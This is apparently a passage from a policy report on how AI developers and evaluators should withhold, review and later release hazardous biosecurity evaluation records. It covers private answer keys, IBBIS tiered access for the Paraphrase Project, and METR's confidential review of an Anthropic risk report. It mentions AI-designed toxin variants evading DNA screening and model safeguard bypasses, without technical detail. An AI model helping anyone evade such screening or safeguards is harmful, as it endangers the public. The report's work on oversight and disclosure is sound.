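These precautions also prevent outsiders from checking the questions. SecureBio commits to publishing errata when it finds a mistake or changes its opinion, and has said it will identify which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. But usually only SecureBio or a reviewer it trusts can find a mistake in a private answer key. An evaluator could let more people look for mistakes by publishing a few harmless questions each year and writing replacements. Ten questions a year would be about 3% of a test as long as the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. The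 evaluator would need to choose at random from the harmless questions, or readers might see only the best ones.

When the hazard falls, the evaluator should change the recorded reason for withholding a question from "hazardous" to "reuse", so that it can publish the question when it retires the test.

### The Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project published a paper with sensitive parts removed and still gave other scientists a way to obtain them, which the H5N1 advisers had been unable to do. It began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used open-source protein-design software to produce thousands of altered versions of a known toxin on a computer. Most got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders.

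According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council read the researchers' paper at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 of the altered versions through it, and it caught almost none of them.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the group was willing to tell people who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This is a sensible test of marginal hazard, since such people gain little from being told.

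For ten months the group worked confidentially with screening companies and other specialists. The companies changed their software, and Horvitz and Wittmann tested the changes by attacking it again with new sequences. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how the group then distributed the fix to DNA suppliers around the world. The Tech reports that the updated software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. Nobody made the proteins, so the number that would have been toxic is unknown.

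The public could learn about the weakness before the journal article appeared. Horvitz and Wittmann's first technical report is dated 27 October 2023, and Microsoft Research lists a preprint on the screening work from December 2024, about 14 months later. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' peer-reviewed paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

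*Science* had rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The H5N1 papers had posed the same problem, but this time the researchers could arrange access themselves. They went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from biology.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers can request the withheld data or code from IBBIS. They say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and software. Approved researchers sign an agreement suited to the tier, which includes a promise not to disclose the contents. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. As far as Microsoft knows,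 this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer continue. AI evaluators should copy the provision for a successor in particular, because an answer key could stay hazardous for decades, while a developer may lose interest in a model's test records within a year and a small evaluator may close.

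The declassification provision is weaker because Microsoft's announcement gives no date, no measurable test of when the risk has subsided, and no rule that would force someone to decide. Permanent funding protects the archive but also removes one pressure to review it. Under this report's definitions, the arrangement is controlled access with possible later release, not an embargo.

AI evaluators would also need to change the non-disclosure terms. A scientist can use the IBBIS data to improve screening without publishing any of it, but a reviewer who finds errors in an answer key needs to be able to say publicly how many answers are wrong and how much the score changes. The agreement should keep the questions and answers confidential but explicitly allow the reviewer to publish those conclusions.

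Access also depends on the committee's judgement, and experts often disagree about what counts as hazardous, as they did in the DNA-screening review described earlier. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans, one of the paper's co-authors, called for more formal norms for making that judgement. Until such norms exist, a custodian could publish how many requests it receives, how many it refuses and how long it takes to answer, so that others can at least see whether qualified reviewers are able to get access.

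## Combining early confidential review with staged public release

In a confidential review, approved outsiders examine the unredacted record before or instead of public release. They can find a wrong answer key or a misgraded transcript while the developer can still postpone the launch, without anyone having to publish the answers. SecureBio's interim findings on GPT-6.2 Astra are the clearest example in biology, because OpenAI supplied a safer version before release.

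Confidential review can also justify a longer embargo. In the earlier falling-hazard example, the best embargo grew from 18 months to 27 when reviewers could do half of the useful checking in confidence. The longer embargo is justified only if they actually do that checking.

### What a reviewer can find in private

One of the best-documented confidential reviews covers the risk from automated research, not biological risk. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and had reported that none of them thought the model met its threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

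Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had gone back to them. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR concluded that the published sentence was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Readers could not have found this mistake from the public report, even though knowing that a survey answer was missing would not help an attacker.

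METR also objected that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so fifteen such answers are compatible with almost any level of risk below 50%. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because people had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. A pre-release reviewer would not have that evidence. It would also be much weaker in biology, because months without an attack are almost no evidence about whether a low-risk rating is right.

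METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The case therefore shows that the procedure can find errors, but not how well reviewers would do with a virology answer key.

### The terms of a useful review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains unusually detailed rules for choosing reviewers. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and managers must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, must approve the choice.

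A biological review needs expertise in both laboratory work and test design, and few people have both. Anthropic allows different reviewers to take different sections, which helps. But both can miss an error if, say, the virologist assumes that the statistician has checked how the graders treated partial answers.

Reviewers can receive an unredacted report without seeing the record behind it. Anthropic promises to redact the reviewers' copy only where the law requires it or to protect its legal rights. METR received a confidential supplement and answers to its questions, but only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it could not check whether Anthropic had pressed the employees to change their minds. Reviewers of an AI-bio evaluation would face the same problem if they received the expert red-teamers' conclusions without the transcripts.

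Reviewers also need time for a second round of questions. METR started on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and delivered its finished review after 52. Anthropic's current policy asks for public commentary within 30 days. Thirty days might be enough for one section but looks tight for a whole Risk Report, which ran to 186 pages in the August 2026 edition.

A reviewer's right to disagree is worth more if the public can see what the reviewer objected to before the developer made changes. METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers refer to the first. The summary of the second reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and the full objection to the survey claim is in an appendix. METR also graded the reasoning, the presentation of the evidence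 and the conclusion separately, so it could accept the conclusion and still call the evidence for it inadequate.

Finally, the reviewer should state publicly whether anything withheld affects the conclusion. Anthropic asks reviewers whether its redactions are justified, whether they balance its interests fairly against the public's, and whether they matter to any disagreement. These questions can miss material that was never in the document. METR noted that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A developer could truthfully report no redactions after omitting most of the record, so the reviewer's statement should cover omissions too.

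The statement should also specify what was tested. NTI (2026), a security non-profit that convenes a working group on biological evaluations, distinguishes tests of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards and the performance of people using AI, and says that none of them directly measures biological risk. A reviewer can therefore confirm a benchmark score without confirming the developer's risk rating.

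### Current arrangements compared

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, developed AEF-1 as a standard for their own independent assessments. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies each part. The table compares SecureBio's practice with Anthropic's policy and METR's pilot.

| | SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | METR's pilot review |
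|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers see | Versions of the model, including, on request, ones without safeguards | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions | One section of the report, a confidential supplement and answers to questions |
| When | Before the model's release | Within a week of the report going to the board and the trust | After the model's release |
| Time | 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra | 30 days | 52 days |
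| Who controls publication | SecureBio, after the developer has identified business secrets | The reviewer, who may not disclose confidential information | Anthropic had a general veto, which it did not use |
| Public statement on redactions | Whether they materially affect the conclusions | Whether they are justified and whether they matter to any disagreement | METR could indicate redactions to its review, and there were none |

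SecureBio runs new tests on the model, while the reviewers of a Risk Report examine the developer's own evidence. New tests can reveal abilities that the developer missed, but they won't reveal a wrong answer in the developer's private answer key. An AI-bio evaluation needs both kinds of review when its conclusion depends on private questions, and a STREAM attestation could report the result of the review of the developer's evidence.

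Anthropic's policy requires external review only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model could be highly dangerous in biology without crossing that threshold. Version 3.2 of the policy, from 29 April 2026, gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases, according to Anthropic (2026). The trust had not used that power when Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

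Timing is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to influence a launch. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model, and they cover models already in public use. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report before the external reviewers receive it. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the external review before the board's review. That would let the board use the findings, but reviewers could still be examining a model that customers already have.

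Government testers are hard to place in the table. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with developers through voluntary agreements, so what they see, when they see it and who may publish the results can differ between developers. Governments also disagree about how much to disclose. UK AISI described a meeting of government institutes that left open what evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since argued for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods, but "selective disclosure" of biological datasets and ways around safeguards.

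A government institute may be able to use classified knowledge of real attackers, which few private reviewers have. But the public can't interpret an institute's silence about a model without knowing whether the institute was free to criticise it. Each agreement with a developer could at least allow the institute to publish when it had access, which versions it tested and whether it disagreed with the developer's rating.

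### Where confidential review can fail

Few people are qualified to do this work. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. The growth is welcome, but at the end of the year about two-thirds of the team, or more if anyone left, had been there for less than twelve months.

Reviewers also depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses the funding and never lets payment depend on the results, but a company can still decline to invite it back. An essay in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. No single company could then punish a critical reviewer by withdrawing funding. Reviewers would still depend on the industry for money, though, and each company would still control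 access to its models. A government levy would give reviewers more independence.

Reviewers may also think alike. The STREAM checklist (McCaslin and colleagues) had eight authors, four of whom worked at METR or SecureBio. Both organisations also had speakers at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum. This overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes a second opinion less valuable. Two reviewers who each find 60% of errors will together find 84% if they miss errors independently, but only 60% if they miss the same ones.

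A reviewer can also miss what the developer missed, especially when working from the developer's own account. Anthropic's February report did not treat the platforms on which contractors rate Claude's answers as a possible source of risk. The company later found that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on those platforms. In August it changed its February risk rating from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, identifies this as the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who checked every sentence of the February argument could easily have missed a platform it never mentioned. Reviewers therefore need to be able to request material outside the report, starting with a list of everywhere the model runs.

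Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader had a 0.5% chance of causing a leak in a given year (an invented figure), six readers would give about a 3% chance of at least one leak that year, and 20 readers would give nearly 10%. The custodian of the record can reduce the risk by letting people read hazardous items only on its own machines and by splitting the work. For example, a statistician can check the grading formula without seeing any protocols.

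The hardest weakness to fix is that nobody outside can check the reviewers' work on secret material. The custodian could plant some known errors in the record and later publish how many the reviewers found. This would measure their detection rate only roughly, since if they found seven out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. But finding none would cast serious doubt on the review.

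### A worked schedule

The schedule below is for a hypothetical closed model that a developer plans to release on 1 March 2027. Its dates are untested judgements based on the cases described so far.

Three outside groups take part. A review team examines the record before release. A custodian, such as a government institute, holds a complete copy, so the developer can't block a release by doing nothing. A panel of five decides disputed releases and extensions by majority vote. The developer can make its case to the panel but has no vote.

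The review team gets the record on 18 January, six weeks before launch, along with versions of the model with and without safeguards. It sends interim findings on 1 February and a final report on 15 February. The developer then has two weeks to repair problems, answer criticisms or postpone the launch. SecureBio produced useful interim findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so allowing two weeks for this stage seems realistic if the record is complete when it arrives.

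| Part of the record | Initial audience | Release trigger | Backstop date | Extension rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, ordinary settings, grading formula, scores, human baseline, risk judgement | Public | The model's release | 1 March 2027 | None |
| A safeguard bypass that the developer can repair | Developer, review team, custodian | 30 days after an outside laboratory confirms the repair in every product that uses the model | 1 September 2027 | Up to 90 days at a time |
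| General-knowledge questions, answers and matching transcripts | Evaluator, review team, custodian | The evaluator retires the test and the panel finds the remaining hazard negligible | 1 March 2029 | One year at a time |
| Protocol-level answers, detailed marking rubric, full threat model | Whoever wrote them, the custodian, and reviewers who need them | The panel finds the marginal hazard negligible | 1 March 2029, then every two years | Two years at a time, after a report by reviewers new to the material |

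On launch day the review team also publishes its own statement of what it examined, what kinds of error it found, whether it agrees with the risk rating, and whether anything withheld or omitted affects that judgement. The developer can ask the team to remove hazardous detail or business secrets, but can't remove a disagreement.

The six-month backstop for a bypass should pressure the developer while people are still using the model. OpenAI repaired the GPT-6.2 Astra weakness in a week, so most repairs should be finished long before September. The two-year period for test questions gives open-weight models time to catch up and lets the evaluator use the test on several successor models. If the evaluator retires the test earlier, the panel considers the questions then.

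Anyone who wants an extension must apply 30 days before the backstop date and say whether the reason is hazard, reuse of the test or commercial secrecy. The panel publishes its decision within a week. If it misses the date, content withheld only for reuse or commercial reasons becomes public. Hazardous content stays private, because a missed meeting shouldn't cause an irreversible release, but the custodian marks it as overdue on a public register. The register also lists the reason for withholding each category, the next date and the number of extensions so far.

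Safeguard bypasses need a different notice rule, because an ordinary register entry could reveal that a model has an unrepaired bypass. The register therefore includes a line for safeguard findings for every model, even if the reviewers found nothing. Until the developer has repaired a bypass, the panel publishes any extension for it only as part of a total across all models.

### Three changes of circumstance

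In each case, the reviewers found a bypass before launch, the developer limited the damage with a temporary filter, and no laboratory has yet confirmed a full repair. The table shows the next date for each part of the record.

| Part of the record | Original date | Model retired on 1 July 2027 | Weights released on 1 June 2027 | Rating found too low on 15 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and scores | 1 March 2027 | No change | New results and rating by 1 June | Corrected rating by 29 June |
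| Safeguard bypass | 1 September 2027 | 31 July, if it fails on the successor | 1 March 2029 | No change |
| General-knowledge items | 1 March 2029 | No change | 1 September 2027 | No change, but any earlier release waits until 14 August 2027 |
| Protocol-level answers | 1 March 2029 | No change | Extra review by 1 September 2027 | No change |

**Early retirement.** Suppose the developer withdraws the model after four months and declares that no other product uses its weights. The review team then tries the bypass on the successor. If the bypass fails, there is no longer a reason for secrecy, and the custodian publishes the details 30 days after the retirement. If it works, it threatens the successor's users, so the custodian keeps to the September date.

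The other dates stay the same, because withdrawing the model doesn't end the test's use or make a protocol safer. The custodian tells the public when the model was withdrawn and whether the developer has kept a version that reviewers can run. Without that version, the 2029 reviewers could still re-mark the answers but couldn't repeat the test.

**Open weights.** The developer decides to let anyone download the model. It has to tell the review team on 2 April, 60 days before release, because the original rating depended on safeguards that users can remove from a downloaded copy. The team repeats its tests without those safeguards, and the public gets a new rating by the day of release. Releasing the weights early would break the agreement, but no outsider could recall them.

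Nobody can now repair the bypass in every copy, so the panel moves it to the same review date as the protocol-level answers. The panel might instead decide that the bypass is hardly worth protecting, since a skilled user can train the refusals out of an open model anyway. It moves the general-knowledge items up to September because the new model may supply the same answers, and checks each question against the nine-in-ten threshold suggested earlier. If a question meets the threshold, the only remaining reason to withhold it is to reuse it. Most protocol-level answers would probably stay private even after the extra review, because an attacker could also use the key to learn which of the model's answers to trust.

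If somebody stole the weights, the developer could not give 60 days' notice. It would tell the custodian immediately, and the panel would review the same dates. The public would learn of the theft once an announcement no longer threatened efforts to recover the files, or after 14 days at the latest.

Suppose a model's rating was too low. On 15 June, an outside researcher notices from the published settings that the model was tested with a much smaller reasoning budget than its rivals. A new run with a larger budget puts it above the developer's High threshold. The developer may raise its own rating immediately, without approval. It has 14 days to tighten its safeguards before the correction becomes public on 29 June. If the developer disputes the finding, the review team still publishes its disagreement that day.

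A public notice gives the old and new ratings, the type of error, the date it was first reported and the products it affects. It doesn't include the questions that exposed the extra ability. Because the original reviewers missed the error, the panel appoints an entirely new team, which reports by 14 August. Until then the custodian pauses the release of transcripts, because the first team may have misjudged their hazard as well. None of these outsiders can make the developer change its safeguards. Unless a regulator has that power, the scheme can only ensure that customers and governments know about the disagreement.

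### The costs of running it

Finding people would probably be harder than finding money, judging by a rough estimate that again uses invented figures. Suppose four reviewers each spend four weeks on a model, the developer's staff spend four person-weeks answering them, an outside laboratory spends two person-weeks checking repairs, and the first two-year review takes six person-weeks. That comes to 28 person-weeks per model. OpenAI has recently replaced its flagship about every 75 days, or roughly five times a year. At that rate, one developer would need about 140 person-weeks a year, equivalent to three full-time specialists. Six such developers would need about 18 specialists, plus people to staff the panel and maintain secure storage.

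Models that share a test can share its two-year review, which would save some of this effort. Reviewers could also do less on a minor update, as long as they still check whether its safeguards have weakened, as they had in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The wait may be the hardest part for developers. The leading model has typically kept its lead for about seven weeks, and the schedule includes six weeks of review before launch. Much of this review can overlap with the developer's own testing, but only if reviewers can start with an unfinished model and repeat the important checks on the final one. SecureBio worked this way on GPT-6.2 Astra. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", so a developer in a close race could decide that a full review is inappropriate just when its own testing is most rushed.

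The later reviews also need funding that nobody can withdraw, since the developer may have lost interest in the model by 2029. The developer should therefore pay for the first two-year review before launch and contribute to an endowment for the rest, much as Microsoft did for the Paraphrase Project's data.
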